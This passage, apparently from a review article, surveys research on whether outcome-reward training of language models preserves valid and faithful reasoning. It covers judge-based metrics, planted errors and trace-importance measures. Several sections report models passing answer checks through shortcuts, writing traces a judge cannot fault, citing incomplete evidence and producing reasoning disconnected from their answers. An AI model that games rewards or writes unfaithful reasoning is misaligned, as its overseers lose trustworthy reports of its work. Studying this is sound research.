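| None | 39.4% | 48.6% |
| Original options | 40.9% | 49.5% |
| Options removed | 40.8% | 50.5% |
| More tempting wrong options | 42.6% | 51.9% |

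Training on open-ended questions, which removed the chance to guess, made no difference to one model and improved the other by one point. Four of the five tests were multiple-choice, which put this training at a disadvantage. Writing better wrong options for the multiple-choice questions helped more, by 1.7 and 2.5 points over the original questions. The paper's main reported gains of more than 3 points are relative to the untrained models. Its repeated runs don't establish how reliable the smaller gains are, because the scores it labels as ordinary training in those runs almost exactly match the untrained models' scores in its main results.

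### A planted error, counted by round

*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) followed a particular flaw through the loop, which none of these other experiments did. It gave a model the false belief that "at most 9" means strictly below 9, then trained the model on its own answers to counting questions, selected only by whether the final count was right. One trace that passed reads "the values below 9 are 7, 1, 13, 7, so there are 4". The model left out a 9 that belonged in the count and included a 13 that didn't, so the two errors cancelled, as in the baker's solution.

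This kind of flaw became rarer. In the first training sets of four runs, 18 of 69 readable traces (26 percent) listed a value above the limit, compared with 95 of 840 (11 percent) over all rounds. The change was larger on test questions where the false belief gives the wrong answer. Before the loop began, 13 of the model's 21 correct traces (62 percent) contained the flaw, and after three further rounds in one run, 16 of 467 (3 percent) did. That fall is far too large to be chance and is a clear case of washing out, although it concerns one run and one easily recognized error.

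However, a different mistake spread at the same time. Suppose the model learns to count every value up to and including the first one at or above the limit. For the list 1, 7, 7, 9, 13 and a limit of 9, this gives the right answer, 4. For 1, 7, 7, 13, it also gives 4, but the right answer is 3. The original false belief happened to give the right answer on questions like the second, where the limit is missing from the list, but the model now increasingly counted too many values.

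Across 27 checkpoints, this overcounting rose with the share of true answers (correlation 0.95), by about 4.5 points for each 10-point gain. The paper presents this as a description rather than a test, because successive checkpoints are not independent. The pattern is still worrying for anyone who measures reasoning only on the training questions. If the limit is always in the list, the wrong rule selects exactly the right values, and even a perfect judge would find nothing to flag in the trace.

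### Guessing compared with dependable shortcuts

How easily a task can be guessed explains much of the difference in how many flawed traces pass an answer filter. When Guo and colleagues added answer options, spurious rewards fell by more than half. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen2.5's wrong steps led to a right answer far more often on four-option science questions than on competition mathematics. Guessability explains much less about what happens to those traces afterwards. Lucky guesses should become rarer with each round even on yes-or-no questions, though more slowly. In Zhang's VSI experiment, by contrast, a random guess almost never works, yet the answer-filtered model's arithmetic flaws hardly changed over five rounds.

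Flaws seem to grow only when there is a reliable shortcut. Such a shortcut is easier to find when a task has few possible answers, but it can also exist when there are many. The overcounting rule gave exact numerical answers, so converting multiple-choice questions to an open-ended format would not have stopped it.

How far this applies to current models is uncertain, because the deduction and image experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and Guo and colleagues' main models date from 2024. A stronger model should guess less often and so produce fewer lucky traces, but it may also be better at finding shortcuts. A decisive experiment would train a recent model for several rounds on the same questions, with and without answer options, and count the flawed traces in each round.

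## Step correctness during reinforcement learning

Wen and colleagues tested their theorem that GRPO favours valid reasoning by checking the reasoning behind right answers at several stages of one training run. As they predicted, the share of right answers with valid reasoning rose from the start of training. But after 400 steps, on questions the model almost always got right, their judge still typically found flawed reasoning behind about 30 percent of its right answers.

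### A run of 400 steps

The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. They followed DAPO, a public recipe for GRPO-style training that includes about 17,000 math problems with whole-number answers. The run took more than two weeks on 32 processors and reached about 44 percent accuracy on AIME 2024, short of the 50 percent DAPO's developers reported.

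Wen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, judge every trace three times. They then applied three alternative rules, which counted a trace as valid if any, most or all of the verdicts were favourable. Suppose the judge misses a certain flaw 40 percent of the time. If its verdicts are independent, a trace with that flaw passes 78 percent of the time under the first rule, 35 percent under the second and 6 percent under the third. Repeated verdicts do not help if the judge misses the same flaw every time.

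The main measure is P(CC|CA), the share of correct answers (CA) that come with a correct chain of thought (CC). For a single question,

P(CC|CA) = right answers with valid reasoning / all right answers = 1 − trace-error rate

The published figures average this over questions, so a question the model got right once counts as much as one it got right every time.

The researchers also split the training questions by difficulty. They sampled 64 attempts at each question from the original model and called it easy if at least one attempt was right.

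The average P(CC|CA) rose steadily for both easy and hard questions throughout training. After 180 steps, accuracy on most easy questions was close to 100 percent, but a substantial fraction of the correct answers still had flawed reasoning. On hard questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of valid traces.

Correct answers with flawed reasoning can become more common even while P(CC|CA) improves. If accuracy on hard questions rose from 10 to 50 percent and the valid share of correct answers rose from 40 to 55 percent, correct answers with flawed reasoning would rise from 6 to 22.5 per 100 attempts. The early values for hard questions are also unreliable, because the original model had failed all 64 attempts and the judge therefore had very few correct answers to assess.

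In the 2026 version of their paper, Wen and colleagues followed the questions that the model eventually mastered. After 400 steps, accuracy on most of these was close to 100 percent, but the median P(CC|CA) was only about 0.7. The trace-error rate for a typical question was therefore about 30 percent, similar to what Ding and colleagues found in their reinforcement-learning run.

These figures also imply that the remaining flawed attempts usually reach the right answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 98 of 100 attempts, and 30 percent of those correct attempts contain flawed reasoning. Then about 29 attempts are flawed but right, and at most 2 are flawed and wrong. Flawed attempts therefore succeed at least about 94 percent of the time, which is too often for them to still be lucky guesses.

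This result seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' expectation that *b*, the success rate of flawed attempts, would fall during training. If the judge is roughly accurate, either *b* rose on these questions or it was already higher than the success rate of valid attempts, and the second possibility would violate the theorem's main assumption. A mixture of flaws like the one in the odds model would explain the result, because training leaves mainly harmless errors and reliable shortcuts.

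GRPO can do little about flawed reasoning on questions the model already answers correctly almost every time. This run used groups of 16 attempts per question. At 98 percent accuracy, 72 percent of those groups contain no failures and so give no learning signal. The paper acknowledges that a reward for right answers alone may never remove these flaws. Any further improvement would have to come from training on other questions.

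### What 1,024 attempts reveal

Other researchers had found that a base model often catches up with its RLVR-trained version when both have many attempts at each problem. They concluded that RLVR only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Wen and colleagues replied that many of the base model's extra successes are guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time.

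Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of *K* attempts has both a right answer and valid reasoning. If *G* sampled attempts contain *D* that meet both conditions, the estimate is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(*G* − *D*, *K*) / C(*G*, *K*)

where C(*n*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* items from *n*. Ordinary pass@k uses the same formula but counts all right answers. For example, if a model gets 4 of 16 attempts right and only one of those has valid reasoning, its pass@4 is 73 percent and its CoT-Pass@4 is 25 percent.

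The comparison used Qwen2.5-32B and the trained model that DAPO's developers released. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k as the number of attempts grew, then overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the answers.

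Some of the base model's right answers came from clearly flawed reasoning. In a problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the model assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the intersection of the diagonals, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480. In another case, it wrote a program that solved the wrong equation, then reported the program's output as 259, which was also correct.

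A large *K* makes the metric sensitive to a lenient judge, because one mistaken approval is enough for a problem to count as solved. If the base model reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning in 20 of 1,024 attempts, a judge that wrongly approves 10 percent of flawed traces has an 88 percent chance of approving at least one of them. Such mistakes would mostly help the base model, so they can't easily explain why it fell behind. Wrongful rejections could explain it if the judge penalized the base model's style. To check for this, the team read traces from problems where the base model had a few right answers but no approved traces, and found the rejections justified.

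RLVR helped less on other tests. On MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, the base model could already produce valid solutions within a few attempts, either because the problems were easy or because it had seen them before. On Minerva, RLVR brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with the training data, since Minerva contains many physics problems and answers that are not whole numbers. That explanation is plausible, but the clearest gains in valid reasoning still come from 60 problems in one competition.

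*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) gives a more favourable account of ordinary pass@k. It reports that, in a manually read random sample of outputs, valid reasoning generally supported most of the right answers, particularly at larger values of *k*. This may be consistent with the measurements above, because "most" would still be true if 30 percent of right answers had flawed reasoning. But it conflicts with the idea that more attempts mainly add lucky guesses.

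### Retraining on traces from different stages

Wen and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend entirely on the judge. They fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B on solutions to the DAPO training questions from four sources: the base model, the first 20 steps of training, steps 180 to 200, and the released DAPO model. For each source, they compared traces the judge had approved, traces it had rejected, and both together.

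Fine-tuning on traces from each successive stage gave higher accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025, and fine-tuning on the DAPO model's traces nearly reproduced that model's own accuracy. This was generally true of the rejected traces as well as the approved ones.

The result for rejected traces suggests that a model can still learn a lot from flawed solutions. Discarding a long trace because of one bad step could also discard a useful strategy and many sound steps. But the experiment measured answer accuracy after one round of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the new models copied the flaws or whether those flaws would have accumulated over further rounds.

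In a comparison close to a single round of STaR, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on its own traces that reached correct answers, then evaluated the result with CoT-Pass@K. They report that the model began to guess less, which fits the odds model's prediction for unreliable guesses.

### Planted errors and the judge

All the figures for P(CC|CA) and CoT-Pass@K depend on a judge that may miss bad steps. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested this in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* by planting errors in 720 solutions that had correct answers. Two Qwen3.5 models had written the solutions to competition and school-exam problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. The judges included the 8-billion-parameter model that Wen and colleagues used, with almost the same instructions and a majority vote over three verdicts.

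| Version of the solution | Accepted by DeepSeek V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6-35B | Accepted by the original 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Right answer replaced by the same wrong one throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

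Changing a number in the middle of a trace had no detectable effect on any judge. The two larger judges responded mainly to wrong final answers, and they accepted more of them when the rest of the trace contained the same wrong answer. The original judge accepted most wrong answers either way.

The judge did poorly on these tests, but the planted errors may be milder than they sound. The program changed one number at random and left every later step alone, so the error usually did not carry through the rest of the solution. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether later steps used the changed number. Lee and colleagues found that about 80 percent of wrong steps in reasoning models' traces did not contribute to an answer, so a judge might reasonably treat many of the changed numbers as typos. Deleting the last quarter of a trace is more serious, although in a long trace that part may only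 recheck an answer the model has already found.

The original judge also responded to something in Wen and colleagues' traces. It rejected 10 percent of the unedited solutions and 8 percent of those with a changed number. If real flaws had looked like the planted ones, it would have rejected about 10 percent of right answers throughout training, regardless of how many traces were actually flawed. Instead, it rejected about 30 percent of right answers on a typical mastered question after 400 steps, and more earlier in training.

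Those rejections can provide a rough minimum for the true rate. If the judge wrongly rejects 10 percent of sound traces and catches every flawed one, a measured rate of 30 percent corresponds to a true rate of 22 percent. If it catches only half of the flawed traces, the same measured rate corresponds to a true rate of 50 percent. Both estimates assume that the judge wrongly rejects sound traces from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 at the same rate, which nobody has established.

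The upward trend in P(CC|CA) is harder to defend than the claim that many flaws remain, because the judge may approve the trained model's style more readily. Wen and colleagues also mention the possibility that the model learned to write traces in which this judge could not find errors. The fine-tuning experiment makes a purely cosmetic change unlikely, because other models also learned more from the later traces, but traces can become more useful for training without containing fewer invalid steps.

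Unfinished judgements can also distort a trend. In Taşaltı and colleagues' experiments, one judge, Gemma 4, reached its token limit on 33 to 54 percent of its judgements of Qwen3.5 solutions to competition problems, and it couldn't approve a solution it hadn't finished judging. When Qwen3.5 wrote long reasoning before its answers, these cases could account for up to 93 percent of the gap Gemma 4 found between ordinary pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64. If reinforcement learning makes traces longer, a judge with a fixed token limit may therefore report more flaws because it runs out of tokens.

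Taşaltı and colleagues also argue that CoT-Pass@k adds little for current models. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, the average gap between Pass@k and CoT-Pass@k at 64 attempts was 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models and only 4.1 points for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The gap is smaller for the newer models partly because a problem keeps its credit if the judge approves just one solution, and these models usually produced dozens of right answers to the problems they solved.

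The approval rate for individual traces is more informative here. The same judge approved 61.6 percent of traces with right answers from the older models and 94.8 percent from the newer ones. Taşaltı and colleagues say that a model gets the judge's approval almost automatically if its answers are usually right and agree with its reasoning. However, a good judge would also approve more traces if the newer models reasoned better. The planted errors show that we can't assume better reasoning explains the increase, and the comparison is between different model families, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training.

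### Miracle steps

Human readers found a similar problem in a smaller model. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps on about 9,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Four annotators then read the model's solutions to problems from four test sets and classified the flaws in solutions that reached the right answer.

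"Miracle step" is the paper's term for a sudden jump to a correct result that the preceding work does not justify. In one example, a solution sets up the wrong equation, finds *x* = −827, and on the next line gives the correct value, *x* = 73. Of the 131 flaws that the annotators classified, 21 were miracle steps. The largest category, with 34, was neglected preconditions, such as dividing by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero. Some readers would accept such a solution if *x* turned out not to be zero.

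To find out where the miracle steps came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without writing any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83 percent of the problems on which the model had made a miracle step, compared with 63 percent for other kinds of flaw. The researchers suspect that the model had memorized many of the answers, but they acknowledge that the link with memorization is only a correlation. The difference could also be due to chance if the comparison rests on only the 21 classified miracle steps or fewer.

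The paper also says that answer-only training reinforces miracle steps, as one would expect if they reliably produce right answers. But it compares two trained models with each other and gives no count of miracle steps in the model before training, so we can't tell whether answer-only reinforcement learning made them more or less common.

The second model learned from a reward for the whole argument. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem, with criteria such as explicit checks of constraints and a stated link between steps. Another 4-billion-parameter model learned to score solutions from 0 to 10 against these rubrics, and its score replaced the answer-only reward. The rest of the training stayed the same.

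Gemini then classified the flaws in both models' solutions. The table gives the counts that the paper reports in its text.

| Flaw behind a right answer | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Errors that do not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71 percent, while harmless errors became more common. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer solutions, which give a model more chances to make a small mistake. One problem, for example, describes a sequence of reflections and shifts and asks where a point was before six repetitions. The answer-only model undid only two of the six repetitions, but got the right answer because the point returns to its starting position every two repetitions. The rubric-trained model identified this pattern and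 used it correctly, then wrote one wrong coordinate while checking its answer.

The 71 percent figure probably overstates the improvement. The counts exclude solutions that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, on the grounds that a rubric reward could not have corrected them. A model trained on rubric scores will presumably earn more perfect scores, so the counts may miss more of its remaining flaws. Even among solutions with the reward model's top score, 17.6 percent were flawed.

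Gemini was much better at detecting flaws than the judges in the planted-error test appeared to be. It flagged 97 percent of the right answers that the annotators considered flawed. It also flagged 17 percent of the sound solutions, and about a quarter of its flags were wrong, although the paper says it raised very few false flags. Its error rates were similar for both models, which makes the comparison between them fairer. The annotators could consult language models, so their verdicts may not have been fully independent of model output.

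Given 1,024 attempts at an AIME 2024 problem, the model's chance of producing at least one solution with a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted was 26.7 percent after answer-only training and 62.6 percent after rubric training. This measure is essentially CoT-Pass@K with a different judge. The gain suggests that the rubric reward helped the model find valid solutions to more problems, but it is weak evidence of what share of the model's right answers had valid reasoning.

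The annotators' own labels make the effect on the trace-error rate look much smaller.

| Right answers read by the annotators | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 251 | 304 |
| Flawed | 152 | 153 |
| Trace-error rate | 38% | 33% |

Even if we treat the traces as independent, a difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in five. The rubric-trained model's right answers covered 139 questions rather than 121, and if the extra questions were harder, the improvement on shared questions may have been larger. But the number of flawed solutions was almost the same. The rubric reward seems to have added sound solutions and changed the kinds of flaw without removing most of the flaws.

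## Whether the answer still depends on the written reasoning

A trace can get worse without gaining false steps. The baker's solution could shrink to "multiply the trays by the rolls, then subtract the sales", or the model could compute the answer, 33, before it writes anything. A judge that checks only for invalid steps would miss both changes.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of decline during GRPO training. Each appeared on nearly half of the 40 tasks, mostly those where accuracy improved by less than 50 points.

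### Cutting the trace short and hiding the question

The first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), builds on an older approach. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) altered a model's trace and observed whether its behaviour changed. Yu and colleagues cut the trace off after each token and make the model answer immediately. If *p*ₖ is the probability of the model's original answer after the first *k* of *T* tokens, then

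CIR = average of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*ₜ) over *k* = 1 to *T*

where *p*ₜ is the probability after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart:

JS(*p*, *q*) = H((*p* + *q*)/2) − (H(*p*) + H(*q*))/2

H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a yes-or-no event. The invented example below cuts the trace at only four points and uses base-2 logarithms, which keep CIR between 0 and 1.

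| Probability of answering 33 | After 25% of the trace | 50% | 75% | 100% | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model works out the answer in the trace | 5% | 10% | 60% | 95% | 0.37 |
| The model settles the answer beforehand | 93% | 94% | 95% | 95% | below 0.001 |

CIR also depends on where in the trace the answer appears. Suppose the probability jumps from 5 to 95 percent. If the jump comes at the end, CIR is about 0.71, but if it comes halfway and the model then checks its work, CIR is about 0.36. A model could therefore lower its CIR by checking more.

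The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether another model can get an answer from the trace without seeing the question. A program deletes the final answer from the trace. GPT-4o-mini then follows the remaining reasoning to an answer, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

Given a full and correct solution to the baker's problem, GPT-4o-mini should reach 33 with or without the question, so SR is 1. Given the one-line plan above, it can reach 33 only with the question, so SR is 0. After the program deletes 33, the solution with two cancelling errors reads "6 × 8 = 46" and "46 − 15 =". If GPT-4o-mini follows those steps literally, it answers 31 both times and SR is 1, even though the arithmetic is wrong and 31 isn't the model's answer.

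### Results on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model, separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of exercises that a program can score. They chose tasks that the model could already do to some extent, ranging from sorting numbers to small Sudoku puzzles, and rewarded it only for its final answer.

CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, so neither measure fell on most tasks. However, CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Across all tasks, larger gains in accuracy went with larger gains in SR (rank correlation 0.57), but not clearly with gains in CIR (0.17).

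If the model wrote vague traces on a task at the start, it tended to write vague traces on that task at the end. The rank correlation between initial and final values was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

On geometry problems, the traces came to include line equations and other calculations that a reader could check. On a task that required a series of operations on a grid of numbers, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to general plans. The most extreme example is Llama-3.2-3B, which Yu and colleagues also trained. Their prompt marked the place for the trace with the words "reasoning process here". After training on futoshiki, a number puzzle similar to Sudoku, the model wrote those three words as its trace.

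### Training without any trace

To test whether the traces helped, Yu and colleagues trained the model again on the same tasks but made it answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model that wrote traces finished about 5 points behind the one that didn't. On tasks where at least one of the measures ended high, it finished about 18 points ahead.

This supports their explanation that the model could learn many of the tasks without written reasoning. The evidence would be stronger if they had grouped the tasks before training, because a model that failed to learn a useful way of reasoning could have ended with low CIR, low SR and low accuracy even on tasks where good traces would have helped.

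When the answer doesn't depend on the trace, valid and flawed traces reach the right answer equally often on a given problem. In the odds model, *a* equals *b*, so neither the filter nor GRPO favours sound reasoning. This could explain some of the flawed traces that Wen and colleagues found on mastered questions, but testing that would require measuring CIR on those questions.

### The right area from the wrong triangle

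CIR and SR can both improve while the reasoning stays wrong. When Yu and colleagues repeated the training on the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. They take this as evidence that training can improve both accuracy and reasoning quality when a task seems to require intermediate steps.

However, the trace they use to illustrate the improvement is flawed. The problem asks for the area of the region where *y* ≥ |*x*| and *y* ≤ 3 − |*x*|. That region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The trained model instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). With a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, the triangle also has an area of 4.5.

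The answer filter would keep this trace. It would probably also get an SR of 1, because a reader who follows the calculation gets 4.5 with or without the question. CIR could also be high if the model used the triangle to find the area. One example doesn't tell us how common such traces were, but it shows why higher scores on these measures are not evidence of a lower trace-error rate. Samineni (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, similarly warns that reinforcement learning can make the steps of a mathematical trace more coherent without producing a valid proof.

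### Two ways to make the trace matter

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a small amount of SFT before reinforcement learning, on eight tasks where both measures had ended close to zero. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote worked solutions, and Qwen2.5-3B learned to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. The table shows approximate averages after reinforcement learning.

| Solutions used for SFT | CIR | SR |
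|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

The run without SFT is the paper's clearest example of hidden decline. Accuracy on the eight tasks rose to about 30 percent, while CIR halved from about 0.1 and SR fell from about 0.2. The researchers picked these tasks for their low final scores, so we can't treat the decline as typical.

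With more SFT examples, accuracy reached about 50 to 63 percent. Even two or eight examples raised SR considerably, though that is surely too few to teach a model to solve eight different tasks. They may have mainly prompted it to write out steps it could already produce. Either way, the examples came from a stronger model, so this remedy adds reasoning from outside the self-training loop.

The second remedy added CIR or SR to the reward:

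reward = score for the answer + weight × CIR (or SR)

With a weight of 1, each measure rose, rewarding one generally raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same. A model could in theory earn the SR reward by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also tested SR after removing restatements of the question, and it still improved.

Neither bonus requires the answer or the steps to be right, so a model can earn the CIR bonus for drawing a wrong answer from a nonsensical calculation. In one published example, the task is to find the fewest swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The model trained with the CIR reward fills two lists with unexplained numbers, including 992, 210 and 689, and gives 557 as the answer. The model trained with only the answer reward writes a vague plan instead, which is no worse as an argument.

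Giving the bonus only when the answer is right would remove part of this problem. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) used such a reward to train Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. The reward for a correct decision was up to 30 percent higher if cutting the reasoning short changed the decision. Decision quality did not improve beyond the normal variation between runs, and Mendi and Bent warn that with only one run per reward, such variation can look like an effect. Yu and colleagues trained three more runs with the CIR reward but could not repeat the SR runs because of cost. Mendi and Bent also caution that removing reasoning can switch a model into a different way of answering, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the content of the trace mattered.

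### Better traces that the model uses less

Training can make traces more useful while making the model rely on them less. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, found this in models that write a short trace assessing an image before rating its quality. They replaced each trace with one the same model had written about another image, then measured how well the model's ratings matched human ratings of the image it was shown. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the two sets of ratings put the images in the same order and 0 means there is no relationship between them.

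| Qwen2.5-VL model | Own trace | Trace about another image |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 7B, rewarded for accurate scores | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 7B, rewarded for correct rankings | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 32B, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| 32B, rewarded for accurate scores | 0.82 | 0.39 |

Before training, giving a model a trace about the wrong image made its ratings almost worthless. After training, such a trace barely affected the ratings of the 7-billion-parameter (7B) models, while the larger model still relied considerably on its trace. Yet the new traces were more informative. When the untrained 7B model was given traces from the model rewarded for accurate scores, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88.

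The choice of test also matters. Replacing the trace with meaningless filler changed the correlations in the table by at most 0.05, even before training. The untrained models evidently didn't need their traces to rate an image, but a misleading trace could still make their ratings worse. Rating an image relies mostly on perception, so these results may not generalize to multi-step mathematics.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reports a different pattern on GSM8K. Sullivan and Koller trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using either RLVR or SFT on solutions from the dataset, and confirmed that the models used their traces to reach an answer. Three other models then tried to guess each answer from parts of the trace without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the guesses matched the trained model's answer less often after RLVR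 than after SFT, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

These RLVR-trained models therefore depended on traces that outsiders found harder to follow, the reverse of what happened with the image models. In one example, a model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Sullivan and Koller argue that such drift happens when a model must discover a new way of solving a task. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and much of its gain came from learning to stop after giving an answer. But Sullivan and Koller compared two training methods rather than each model before and after RLVR, so the results don't show how much the traces changed over time.

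### Missing evidence behind a correct verdict

Requiring a model to cite evidence is another way to check whether its work supports its answer. In *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a model can search a collection of documents up to three times. It must then decide whether they support a claim, refute it or don't contain enough information, and list the evidence for its decision. Because there are only three possible verdicts, the model can easily be right after checking just part of the claim.

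He et al. gave 2 points for a correct verdict, up to 1 for citing the right evidence and 1 for following the required format. They multiplied the verdict points by a validity weight. For "support" and "refute" verdicts, the weight was 1 if the model cited all the necessary evidence, 0.5 if it cited more than half and 0 otherwise. The table shows the total for a correct verdict when the claim needs three pieces of evidence, assuming the right format and no irrelevant citations.

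| Necessary evidence cited | Without the validity weight | With the validity weight |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| Two of three | 3.67 | 2.67 |
| All three | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Without the weight, citing all the evidence rather than a third of it adds only 0.67 points. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained without the weight, the share of responses that cited all the necessary evidence fell sharply after about 60 steps. The share later partly recovered but stayed below that of the run with the weight. He et al. infer that the model had learned a shortcut.

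The accuracy figures don't show whether this decline was hidden. The measure they plotted, verification accuracy, generally counts a verdict only if it is correct and the model cited all the necessary evidence. Without the weight, it was lower throughout training, as one would expect if more evidence was missing. We would need the accuracy of the verdicts alone to tell whether they kept improving while the evidence got worse, and that was not reported for this comparison.

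They reported both measures for the model trained with the weight. On FEVEROUS, one of the test sets, verdict accuracy rose from 49.6 to 61.2 percent and verification accuracy from 24.2 to 36.3 percent. The share of correct verdicts that met the evidence requirement therefore rose from about 49 to 59 percent. This suggests the two can improve together when the reward depends on both, although "not enough information" verdicts did not require complete evidence.

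Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *RAGEN-2* that traces can get worse before accuracy falls. They trained models, mainly Qwen2.5-3B, on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles and tested how reliably a trace could be matched to the input that produced it. The traces became more generic well before the success rate fell.

### Larger models and harder questions

Most of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the results seem to depend on model size. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with low CIR and SR on most tasks, while SR generally improved for the 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model still ended with a CIR near zero on some tasks.

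Much larger models can also write reasoning after settling on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). On easy questions that mainly required recall, they could read the final answer from the model's internal activity long before the written trace revealed it. On difficult science questions that required several steps, they found genuine reasoning. This fits the finding that traces matter more when a model can't easily answer without them. However, the study did not follow the models through training, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning made them rely less on what they write.

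## Training on deliberately corrupted traces

Many of the flawed traces a model writes come from hard problems. If a model trained on those traces does worse, it is difficult to tell whether the errors or the problems are the cause. Researchers can separate the two by planting errors in a chosen share of correct solutions. Every condition then uses the same problems, so a consistent difference between the trained models must come from the errors.

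In the largest of these experiments, reinforcement learning restored nearly all the accuracy lost to the planted errors, but that experiment measured only final answers. A separate experiment on mazes, in which a program checked every step, showed that accuracy could rise while valid traces became rarer.

### Six planted errors

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained OLMo-2-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K. To make the planted errors realistic, they first ran a short round of GRPO and collected 601 solutions with wrong answers. Two of the researchers sorted 93.5 percent of these into six types of error. A program then planted one error of a given type in a correct solution and recalculated the lines after it.

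The table applies their method to the first equation of the baker's solution, 6 × 8 = 48 and 48 − 15 = 33.

| Planted error | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 6 × 8 = 46 | 46 − 15 = 31 |
| Number from nowhere | 6 × 212 = 1272 | 1272 − 15 = 1257 |
| Wrong operator | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 | 0.75 − 15 = −14.25 |
| Wrong number from the problem | 6 × 15 = 90 | 90 − 15 = 75 |
| Unnecessary step | 6 × 8 × 15 = 720 | 720 − 15 = 705 |
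| Missing step | 6 = 6 | 6 − 15 = −9 |

The researchers planted the error in either the first or the last equation, and in 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 percent of 6,913 solutions. They also varied the final answer. For the wrong calculation, the three versions would be:

- Wrong trace, wrong answer: the trace reaches 31 and the answer is 31.
- Wrong trace, right answer: the trace reaches 31 but the answer is 33.
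- Right trace, wrong answer: the trace reaches 33 but the answer is a different number.

Misra and colleagues combined six types of corruption, two locations, ten ratios and three pairings to make 360 corrupted training sets, plus one clean set. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of the 361 sets, then trained every copy with GRPO on the GSM8K problems, with a reward based on the correct answers.

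### Accuracy before and after GRPO

After SFT alone, the model trained on clean solutions scored an average of 43.61 percent. The average fell steadily as the share of corrupted solutions grew, reaching 13.80 percent when every solution contained an error. GRPO then raised the model trained on clean solutions to 60.71 percent, and the models trained on corrupted solutions to within half a point of that at every corruption ratio.

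These scores are pass@2, with two attempts per problem. A score of 60 percent means a single attempt succeeds about 37 to 60 percent of the time, depending on how evenly successes are spread across problems.

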